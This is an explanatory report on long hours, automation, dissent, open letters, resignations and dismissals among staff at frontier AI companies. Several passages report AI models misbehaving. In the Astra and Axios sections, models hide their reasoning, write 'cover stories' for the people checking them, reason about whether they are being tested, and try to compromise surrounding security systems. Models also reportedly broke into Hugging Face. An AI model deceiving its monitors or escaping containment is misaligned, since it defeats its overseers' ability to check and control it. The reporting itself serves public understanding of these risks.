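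Batson also said that work is hard to plan because researchers can't be sure how models will behave, and problems can turn up at any time. Some companies appoint "captains" who watch a model's outputs closely in short rotations. Batson compared the intensity to working in a Covid-19 testing laboratory during the pandemic.

Workers disagree about how much choice they have. Those who spoke to the Wall Street Journal repeatedly said they chose to work long hours, though many also said the hours had worn them down. In Interconnects' *Burning out*, an AI researcher who found the Journal article true to life admits to often feeling like a work addict. Those who spoke to the BBC described pressure from managers. Both accounts may be accurate, because a distinguished researcher in high demand can refuse a task much more easily than an engineer whom Meta has "drafted".

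Records of working hours could help separate these causes. If deadlines matter most, hours should fall sharply after each release. If competition matters most, they should fall if all the companies slow down together, as Dario Amodei and Sam Altman have proposed. People driven mainly by the danger might keep working long hours in both cases. No company appears to have published such records.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, reports that documented workweeks devoted to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. OpenAI attributes the rise to new hires and to researchers who moved over from other work, so the figure does not measure how long each person worked. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article about the report, misreads the rise as a longer working week for safety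 staff.

AI tools have not obviously shortened the working week. Early in 2026 OpenAI urged other companies to try a four-day week. A former employee told the BBC that OpenAI never tried one while they worked there, but they left before the recommendation. Stronger evidence comes from Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, who studied 200 employees of an American technology company from April to December 2025. Willison (2026), in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, reports that the employees worked faster, worked more hours of the day and kept several tasks going at once, the last partly because AI felt like a partner. Neil Thompson, who studies innovation at MIT, told the BBC that people fill the time they save with more work. In the Greek version of the article on Reporter.gr, he adds that some choose to do so and others feel they must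 prove their worth.

### Anthropic's study of its own engineers and researchers

In August 2025 a team at Anthropic that included Deep Ganguli surveyed 132 engineers and researchers there, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 transcripts of staff using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in February and August. Anthropic (2025) published the results that December as *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*.

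On average, staff said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier. They estimated that it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%. About one in seven thought it had more than doubled their output. They said they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without it, including tasks such as building optional dashboards or tidying old code.

The last figure changes what a 50% gain means. If 27% of the 59% was extra, then about 16% of all their work was extra. Someone whose output rose from 100 units to 150 would have produced about 24 of those 150 only because Claude was available. The other 126 are work they would have done anyway, a gain of 26%. This assumes that people's estimates of their work translate directly into output, which is generous, since METR found that experienced developers overestimated how much AI sped them up.

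More than half the respondents said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. Some may have taken this to mean no checking at all, and others only a light check. Respondents handed over tasks that were dull, unimportant or easy to verify, and kept most design decisions and anything that required a sense of what the team needed. One engineer used Claude less for more exciting tasks. Staff often gave it harder tasks as they came to trust it, and one compared this to using Google Maps at first only on unfamiliar routes and later on the daily commute.

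The transcripts show the same shift towards harder tasks and less supervision.

| Measure in Claude Code transcripts | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Actions Claude took in a row without human input | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Human messages per session | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Average difficulty of tasks, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Sessions that built new features | 14.3% | 36.9% |
| Sessions that designed or planned code | 1.0% | 9.9% |

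In the interviews, some people worried about losing their skills. An engineer who tracks down a fault by hand also reads unrelated code and gradually learns how the whole system works. Claude often goes straight to the problem, so the engineer learns less. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision", because people need programming skill to check Claude's work and may lose that skill by relying on Claude. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as clever in a dangerous way, like the idea of a very talented junior colleague, and only someone with experience would have seen the problem. One interviewee worried less about losing the ability to do tasks alone than about whether they could keep using AI safely.

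Others were calmer about losing their skills. One was sure their skills were fading but thought they could recover them if necessary. Another said that people who worry about getting rusty assume programming will one day go back to the way it was. Some engineers now occasionally solve a problem by hand to keep their skills.

Employees also asked Claude first about things they used to ask a colleague. One employee sent it 80 to 90% of their questions. About half the interviewees said their teams worked together as before, and some were glad not to take up a colleague's time. But a senior engineer was sad that junior staff came to them with questions less often, though the engineer admitted that junior staff now got better answers and learned faster.

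Many interviewees did not know what their own jobs would be in a few years. One felt they were coming to work every day "to put myself out of a job". Another was optimistic about the near future but expected AI to eventually make them and many others irrelevant. These engineers showed the same ambivalence that Hagtvedt found among developers in 2018 and 2019, but they also thought their own work might eliminate their jobs.

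The way the team recruited people probably made the productivity figures too high. It found 68 respondents through posts on internal message channels. It also wrote to 207 people in 20 teams, 64 of whom replied, and interviewed the first 53 people who responded. People who were enthusiastic about Claude had more reason to answer quickly. The answers weren't anonymous, and the respondents were judging a product that their employer sells. The pressure to be positive makes their worries more believable, since nobody gained by telling a company researcher that their skills were fading. But for most of these worries, the study doesn't report how many people shared them. It also can't show whether anyone used the saved time to go home earlier.

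### How far automation has moved since August 2025

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that as of May Claude had written more than 80% of the code that staff merged into the company's shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The latest figure, above 90% for September 2026, comes from the documents Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, as Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports. According to the same documents, engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing Claude's work.

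The two percentages may not measure the same thing. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing doesn't define a "contribution" or say how much of the code goes into use without human changes. Writing most of the code also doesn't mean doing most of the work. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that by the company's own measure Claude led 26% of its AI research and development and worked alongside staff on about 90%. More than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so that is nearly six agents per employee, including those who don't write code.

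OpenAI's measurements show that automation is advancing unevenly. Its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. In a survey of 101 research staff, people generally thought they were still better than AI at judging which ideas were worth pursuing. One who works on pre-training agreed but was not at all sure this would stay true for long.

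### Losing track of one's own projects

*When AI builds itself* includes remarks that employees made in internal discussions in May 2026, which Anthropic printed with their permission. One person had written no code for about five months. Another described days when everything works and nothing they do seems to matter, because "everything is automated and better and faster than I ever will be". On other days everything breaks and they cannot tell why. On those days, the employee wrote, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

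The employee has lost track of decisions made in their name on a project they are responsible for. This differs from uncertainty about how a new model will behave. In ordinary programming, people remember roughly why they wrote a piece of code, which helps them repair it. Someone who described a goal and approved the result has fewer such memories.

This is likely to become more common as engineers produce more code. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who spent an hour a day in 2024 reading code before merging it would need eight hours to read that much more at the same speed. By the third quarter, according to the share-sale documents, code contributed per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level, which would take more than 45 hours a day to read. Engineers therefore have to read less carefully,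 read only some of the code, or have Claude review it. Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes. When the company tested this reviewer on old code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

Anthropic also reports that staff correct Claude or take over from it less and less often. In May Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude counts a session as a success if Claude clearly completed the task without needing corrections. An engineer who no longer follows the work closely will also make fewer corrections. Better code probably accounts for much of the improvement, but the measure cannot show how much comes from people paying less attention.

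The quotations are limited evidence, because Anthropic's writers chose them and nobody has said how many of the company's employees feel the same way. They are more candid than most company publications, but they also help Anthropic argue that AI is changing its work very fast. A simple test would be to ask engineers, a week after merging a change, to explain how it works and why they chose that approach, and then to compare their explanations of changes they wrote with those of changes they only approved.

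### Lonely work

Fiona Fung, who leads engineering for Claude Code, said on Lenny's Podcast that her team had begun to find the work lonely because everyone spent so much time with their agents. *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees’ work a ‘lonely experience’* (Rogelberg, Fortune, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded with hackathons and lunches where colleagues watch one another use Claude Code. Fung thought both had worked well and said she learned something every time she watched someone else. This is a manager's assessment of her own remedy, and she did not say how many people had felt lonely.

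An employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* says work used to run on "a gift economy of small favors between humans". Someone would ask for help with a script, and each favour left a small debt and some awareness of what the other person was doing. Claude helps faster and leaves no debt. Losing these exchanges may therefore make people both lonelier and less aware of one another's projects.

OpenAI has seen a similar change. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that researchers there post less on an internal channel for asking colleagues for help with faults, and that one team has closed its human-staffed support sessions. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once. When the company asked what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their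 team's headcount. The question was hypothetical and concerned output, so the answer shows how much of a team's output researchers now attribute to the agents, not whether they would rather work without other people.

Meta's problems had more to do with management. Members of its 6,500-person Applied AI team complained of menial tasks and little contact with other employees. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, admitted in an internal email that the company had communicated atrociously about the reorganisation. He promised bigger budgets for travel and social events and better office kitchens. These might reduce isolation, but they would not make the tasks less menial or let "drafted" engineers choose their projects.

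### Secrecy and life outside the company

There is little direct evidence of how secrecy affects researchers' friendships, but company practice does give staff things they cannot discuss outside work. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than with no AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. The company did not announce the model until April. Until then, researchers who believed their working lives had just changed could discuss the reason with colleagues but not with a partner or an old friend.

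Researchers who work through weekends and are sworn to secrecy have few chances to hear what outsiders think. Batson told Olsen and Bobrowsky that he no longer had time for social media. He focused instead on Anthropic's internal message channels, where colleagues discuss theories and experiments. Sewak said that people at the leading companies had no time for friends, hobbies or the people they love. Secrecy does not prevent all conversation, however. Jasmine Sun's friends at frontier companies talked freely about their fears in off-the-record interviews with her, without, as far as her account shows, revealing unreleased results.

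Some leaders take security much further than their staff. The Information reports that Amodei wrote early memos at OpenAI on offline computers to prevent hacking, and worried that he might be kidnapped in China by people seeking research secrets. He has been a far more valuable target than an ordinary engineer, so his precautions are a poor guide to how most employees live.

Social life also tends to lead back to work. Anthropic's employee book club ordered 100 copies of Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb and invited him to speak, taking up a comparison with the bomb that some staff had made to Kevin Roose in 2023. Researchers can face criticism at house parties, as happened at the one Lovkush described, but mostly from people who already know the arguments.

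Reports of shared housing are about start-ups. Browser-Use, a seven-person company that makes tools that let AI systems use web browsers, works from a "hacker house" where people live and work. No similar reports have appeared about staff at frontier companies, who earn enough to rent their own homes. Some of these companies serve food at the office at weekends.

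## Speaking up, holding back and leaving

Researchers who doubt what their company is doing can say so, leave or keep quiet. The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of these options in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its members or customers can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty, meaning attachment to the organisation, makes people slower to leave and gives voice more time to work.

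Managers listen more carefully to people who might leave. But if leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which could go on providing poor service because its most demanding customers had switched to lorries.

He also noticed that exit works badly against a harm that reaches everyone. An official who resigns over a reckless war still has to live through it, unlike a customer who can escape a bad railway by no longer using it. Officials in that position often convince themselves that they must stay to prevent something worse, and Hirschman thought this belief grew stronger as the danger grew. AI researchers who fear extinction face the same difficulty, because resigning would not protect them.

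### Letters from 2024 and February 2026

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of major AI companies, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Rodríguez, 2024). They wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, create an anonymous way to report concerns to directors, regulators and independent experts, encourage open criticism, and not punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

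These signers were asking for the freedom to speak up at all, a few weeks after the news about OpenAI's lifelong non-disparagement clause. All four who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. Neel Nanda signed under his own name as a Google DeepMind employee. He, Daniel Ziegler and William Saunders also signed the much larger statement of July 2026. By then Ziegler and Saunders, who had both left OpenAI, worked at Anthropic.

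*We Will Not Be Divided*, from February 2026, responded to Pentagon pressure on AI companies to drop limits on how it could use their models. Anthropic had refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that kill without human oversight, and employees of its competitors Google and OpenAI asked their own leaders to refuse as well. They argued that the pressure worked only as long as each company feared the others would give in, so they wanted staff at every company to know where their counterparts stood. Google nevertheless reached an agreement with the Pentagon in April. In the Financial Times investigation, a Google DeepMind employee later linked that agreement to colleagues' distress.

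### What *Pacing the Frontier* asked for

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The signers asked the US government to support an "international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" progress at the "frontier of automated AI development", because they saw a real risk that AI capabilities would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them. Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

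The signers were asking for the means to slow down later, and did not ask any company to act immediately. Peter Wildeford, who leads policy at the AI Policy Network and had spoken to many of them, said "they don't want a pause", according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They wanted the option to pause later, with a third party to support it.

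*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), by a GitHub user, contains a copy of the public list saved on the day of publication. The list then had 1,134 signers, of whom 267 (24%) were anonymous, and 70 people had left comments. Willison reports that the total reached 1,324 by early August. The shares of staff in the table come from Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes. Trask divided slightly later signature counts by each company's employee count on LinkedIn.

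| Employer | Signers on 28 July | Approximate share of staff | Public comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% | 22 |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% | 15 |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% | 16 |
| Meta | 62 | No estimate | 14 |
| Others | 18 | No estimate | 3 |

The Google percentage is particularly rough because Trask used a staff total of about 10,000, but some signers worked in other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. xAI was the only leading American developer conspicuously missing.

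### What the 70 comments were about

The totals below show how many comments fall under each theme. A comment can fall under several, and another reader might sort a few of them differently.

| Theme | Comments, out of 70 |
|---|---|
| Competition pushes companies or countries to go too fast | 20 |
| Countries need to cooperate | 18 |
| Reservations about slowing down or about how governments would do it | 9 |
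| A wish to slow down, beyond having the option | 6 |
| The writer is frightened | 3 |
| Progress has outrun the writer's own expectations | 3 |
| The writer's own employer is adding to the danger | 1 |

Many commenters use the race argument to support regulation. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" that nobody was willing to leave on their own. Others hoped the statement itself would help. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people in China, the United States and the companies saw that the others also wanted to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to establish this kind of common knowledge, which was also the aim of the February letter.

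The signatories disagreed widely, and several had reservations. Danny Sawyer of Google expected pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but signed in the belief that a planned attempt would be better than one governments improvised in a crisis. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he distrusted any government with technology this powerful. David Clyde, who works on pre-training at OpenAI, was afraid of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future.

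Clyde's comment adds to the evidence about the certainty trough, since engineers who train the largest models rarely describe their views in public. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pre-training at Anthropic, wrote in another comment that models do more of his team's work every month and that he was not sure "if or where it tops out". Joseph sounded calm and Clyde did not, although they do similar jobs. Two comments cannot show what other pre-training staff think, but they do show that working closely on training runs does not guarantee either calm or fear.

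Swante Scholz of Google was the only commenter to write that their own company was adding to the danger, by contributing to race dynamics that make a catastrophe more likely. Nearly everyone else referred to "labs", "the industry" or "society". Because the commenters were writing to persuade a government, the near absence of guilt in their comments is only weak evidence that signers don't feel it. Geoff Penington of OpenAI came close to expressing guilt in a remark elsewhere that Mowshowitz quotes. He said he used to wish that big gains in training were easier to find, but now rather wished they were harder.

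Of the signers at Meta, 23% commented, compared with 4% at Anthropic, perhaps because few people signed at Meta and those who did were unusually committed. Five of the 267 anonymous signers commented, compared with 65 of the 867 who gave their names. One of the five, at Anthropic, wrote that outsiders often suspect the companies' claims are marketing and "don't realize the debate inside the companies" is whether AI will advance itself beyond human control in two years or four.

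### What a signature does not show

Most of these people were not dissenting when they signed. Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and their companies endorsed the statement. Hirschman mainly studied people who complain to the managers of their own organisation. Here managers and staff complained together to a government, so a signature does not show that a person disagrees with their employer. Signing may also have been a safe way to express worry without criticising any particular decision at work.

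A signature also doesn't show which danger a person had in mind. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected to the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspected that the public would think it referred to recent break-ins, while many signers meant that future AI could destroy humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is ambiguous, but thinks it was the right choice because it let people with different fears sign. He is probably right about the tactic, but the ambiguity makes the list nearly useless as a survey of what people fear. David Krueger told Nolan that many signers probably felt a general unease with several causes.

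Senior people are also overrepresented on the list. Mowshowitz notes that the organisers seem to have focused on prominent employees, who signed at a far higher rate than the 4% Trask counted across all staff at the three companies. The list is therefore good evidence that many leading researchers wanted the option to slow down, but it doesn't show much about the typical engineer.

### How OpenAI slowed Astra

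A company can hold back by delaying a model's training, delaying its release or limiting who can use it. OpenAI did all three to some extent with Astra in August 2026. Researchers' fears may have influenced these company decisions, but the published record documents the decisions much better than the fears.

On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking skill in its model Astra. OpenAI gives a model this rating if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general instruction. The company paused work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security rules.

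*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported wider delays. The company had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It had also expanded its automatic monitoring, which used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

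The largest run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI published that account on 1 September, when it confirmed the Critical rating and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. One reason it gave was a test built from the hardest hacking tasks, in which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to compromise the surrounding security systems in 56% of trials and Astra never did. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra went on sale on 3 September, with its most advanced hacking abilities open to only a small group of testers. The release came 27 days after OpenAI's first public warning.

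The delay was real and, by OpenAI's account, costly, but it was short, and the company itself decided when its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI had promised in its safety framework to strengthen safeguards at this level, so it might have slowed down even if no employee had been worried.

Most reports of how staff felt in those weeks are indirect, like the remark about researchers' concern from Dan Shipper, who runs another company. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. His argument reflects Hirschman's point about the threat of exit, but Freedman was also an outsider. Axios listed four people who had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Joshua Achiam, a former head of mission alignment, but did not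 give their reasons, which could have been safety, better jobs or tiredness.

Anthropic made a different choice in the same month from OpenAI, which paused some training and then released the model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", but it carried on training and did not slow development broadly. It argued that a pause was unnecessary if staff followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report.

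### Doubts about releasing the strongest models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The article draws on more than two dozen people "familiar with the internal debates". Some of them work outside the companies, although Novara Media's summary suggested they were all staff.

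The sources said recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years. The same advances had made the models very hard to contain in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" to satisfy the people checking it.

The sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problem could be solved, others wanted companies to keep future models for internal use, and some wanted them to stop training new ones. Researchers also feared that executives would choose profit over safety, a worry that would remain even if the technical problem turned out to be easy.

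| | What people reported feeling | What the company decided |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Concern among researchers, according to outsiders | Paused some training for two weeks and released Astra on 3 September with limits |
| Anthropic, August | Little reporting | Kept "Model 2" in-house and continued development |
| OpenAI, November | Many doubted that the strongest models could be released safely, and some wanted training to stop | Adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases |
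| Anthropic, November | The same doubts | Delayed pre-training of a recent model to improve security, and said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost |

Neither company mentioned ending training in its reply to Mills. The replies don't show whether managers had discussed or rejected the idea.

Keeping models in-house is a limited remedy. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The attack on Hugging Face supports this, because one of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Business Today's *Stop training new models*, a summary of the Axios report, says researchers also saw risks in internal use. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI had objected in his comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that rules covering only public models would move the strongest systems out of outsiders' sight and into the hands of a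 select few. A researcher who fears a model escaping and one who fears a company with too much power could therefore want opposite decisions about the same release.

Mills's report gives no number for "many employees." Two dozen people would be about 0.15% of the roughly 16,000 employees LinkedIn showed for the two companies in July. Mills's sources were describing a debate as well as their own views, and a well-placed person can know what dozens of colleagues think. But people tend to talk most with colleagues who agree with them, so the report is better evidence of the debate than of how many people are on each side.

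### Three resignations

Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in June, and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September. All three publicly explained why. Their statements differ in almost everything except the decision to leave, though journalists often treat such departures as one continuing protest.

| | What he was unsure of | What he thought was at stake | What he could not accept |
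|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma | Whether people's wisdom would grow as fast as their power | Many connected crises, of which AI is one | Pressure to set aside "what matters most" |
| Turner | Who inside Google could change its contracts | What government agencies do with the technology | Google's business with the Department of Homeland Security |
| Coxon | Whether anyone could understand or control the next models | Everyone's lives, by the end of the decade | A race that private companies had chosen to enter |

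Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, wrote in his letter that the world was in peril "not just from AI, or bioweapons". Gizmodo reports that a footnote about a "poly-crisis" cites a book of spiritual philosophy. PC Gamer mocked the letter, which has four footnotes and ends with a poem. Its one complaint about work is that it is hard to let values govern actions and that "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Sharma wrote that he had seen this in himself, in the organisation and in society, so the complaint was not mainly an accusation against his employer.

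*Anthropic 'Head of the Safeguards Research Team' Resigns*, by armageddonprose, claimed that Sharma had cited pressure to set aside safety concerns for a competitive edge, but the passage it quotes mentions neither safety nor competition. Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* put a remark about coming to work every day to put oneself out of a job beside Sharma's words, but an unnamed participant in Anthropic's study of its own staff had made that remark months earlier.

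Turner's complaint was the most specific, since it was about contracts that already existed. He says he wrote to Jeff Dean about them before he left. Of the three cases, his best fits Jameton's idea of moral distress, because he was sure what Google should do and could not make it happen. Google could have resolved his complaint by ending the contracts, whereas no single company could have resolved Coxon's, and it is hard to think of any policy that would have resolved Sharma's.

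Coxon had also spoken up before leaving. He signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July and resigned six weeks later. Some headlines about his three years "at the lab" obscured the fact that he had spent only four months at Anthropic, after working at OpenAI. In his posts, which Calcalist quotes at length, he called entering the race's "endgame" a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

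He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, but in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners, and he thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pressing ahead. He was objecting to the company's course, and his statement is not evidence that it broke any particular rule of its own.

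Saying so cost him his Anthropic shares. He said employees have to stay six months before they own any, and he left two months short. He kept his shares in OpenAI, which he criticised just as publicly, so his accusations could only have hurt his remaining investment. He is therefore unlikely to have been exaggerating for money.

Critics questioned Coxon's expertise. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, compared asking him about extinction to asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). The comparison is partly fair, because training models does not make someone an expert on how societies collapse. But Coxon is a good witness to what he saw at work. He told Axios that models thinking about whether they were in a test was "just a daily fact of working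 with these AIs", and he told the BBC that some colleagues were considering buying rural property in case of unrest. Considering such a purchase is unusual evidence of fear because it involves money, though he did not say how many colleagues he meant.

Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon within hours. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes all three. The warning about the end of the decade was Coxon's, and the estimate of more than 10% was Evan Hubinger's. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". In a thread he posted in a personal capacity, Marks said the companies persisted because of commercial incentives and a belief that their rivals were less responsible.

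In Hirschman's terms, Hubinger and Marks chose voice with loyalty, and they could say nearly as much as Coxon without resigning. Coxon himself asked other researchers to call for different conditions, not to quit, according to Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Fortune (2026) counted at least four similar warnings from more senior people since 2023 and said Coxon's differed mainly in its reach, with more than 100 million views. His exit gave more force to a message that people inside the company were already free to voice. Anthropic responded that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

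### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press (2026) gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

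The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he communicated with the evaluator METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher may have permission to talk to an outside evaluator and still send it material the company's rules protect. A company may enforce a rule strictly against critics and ignore the same breach by others. To judge the dispute, an outsider would need to know what the rules allowed, what the three sent to METR, and how OpenAI had treated similar disclosures by employees who had not criticised it. Neither side has made all of this public.

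All three had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Wang had left a comment warning that companies' default incentives would lead to an unsafe race. The signatures are unlikely to explain the dismissals, since OpenAI endorsed the statement and more than 300 other employees signed it. Disclosing information to an evaluator is riskier than signing a statement, because it involves facts the company controls and not just opinions. It is also more useful to outsiders, who otherwise can't check whether a researcher's alarm is justified. A month earlier Sam Altman had agreed to let outside evaluators work inside OpenAI, and employees who deal with these evaluators need to know exactly what they may disclose.

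Colleagues who believe the three lost their jobs for talking too freely to METR will be more careful, even if that belief is false. OpenAI could reassure them more by publishing clear rules about what staff may share with evaluators than by issuing a denial.

### People who stay silent

Most employees of frontier companies have not signed a statement, spoken to a reporter or resigned over doubts, and outsiders cannot tell why. Some presumably agree with their managers or think the danger is small. Others may be frightened but bound by confidentiality terms, waiting for shares to vest, worried about a visa, or convinced that they can do more by arguing in private.

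Silence is harder to interpret than refusal to take part in an ordinary survey, because people's reasons for staying silent can be connected to the view being measured. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 employees, and 100 at each sign a letter raising concerns. At the first, 200 people are worried and half of them sign. At the second, where speaking up is more dangerous, 800 are worried but only one in eight signs. Both letters have the same number of signatures, although four times as many people are worried at the second company.

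The signing rates for *Pacing the Frontier*, 9.8% at Anthropic and 3.3% at OpenAI, don't show that concern is three times as common at Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive had signed, which made it safe for staff to sign too, while Altman is not among the key OpenAI signers that Mowshowitz lists. Anthropic also recruits people who care about safety. The percentages don't show how much each factor contributed to the gap.

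Departures add a further distortion because they can lower the share of worried researchers without anyone changing their mind. If four of the eight worried people on a team of 20 leave and four calm people replace them, the share falls from 40% to 20%. A company could therefore report improving morale partly because its unhappiest researchers had gone. At least six people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July have since left their companies, counting Coxon, Achiam, David Robinson and the three whom OpenAI dismissed.

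Insiders' descriptions of their colleagues don't solve the problem, because they conflict and none is based on a count. Marks wrote that senior employees are the most concerned, and Coxon said that executives express fear in private. But several employees of frontier companies told Mills that executives were out of touch with the severity of the risks. Perhaps senior people fear extinction in general but take current problems too lightly, or perhaps Marks was thinking of senior researchers and Mills's sources were thinking of business leaders.

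Social scientists use list experiments to measure opinions that people are afraid to admit. Researchers divide employees at random into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I worked last weekend", and each person reports only how many are true of them. The other group sees the same four and a sensitive one, such as "I think my company should stop training more capable models". Nobody reveals which statements are true of them, except in the rare case where none or all are. If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.5, the difference suggests that 40% agree with the sensitive statement.

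This privacy makes the estimate less precise. With 200 people in each group and answers that typically vary by about one statement, the margin of error would be plus or minus 20 percentage points, so if the estimate were 40%, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 60%. With 2,000 in each group, the margin would fall to about six points, but the survey would need a quarter of all the staff LinkedIn showed at OpenAI and Anthropic in July. An outside team would need the companies' staff lists to reach that many people, and employees would have to trust that nobody could trace their answers. No published study of frontier company staff appears to have used the method.
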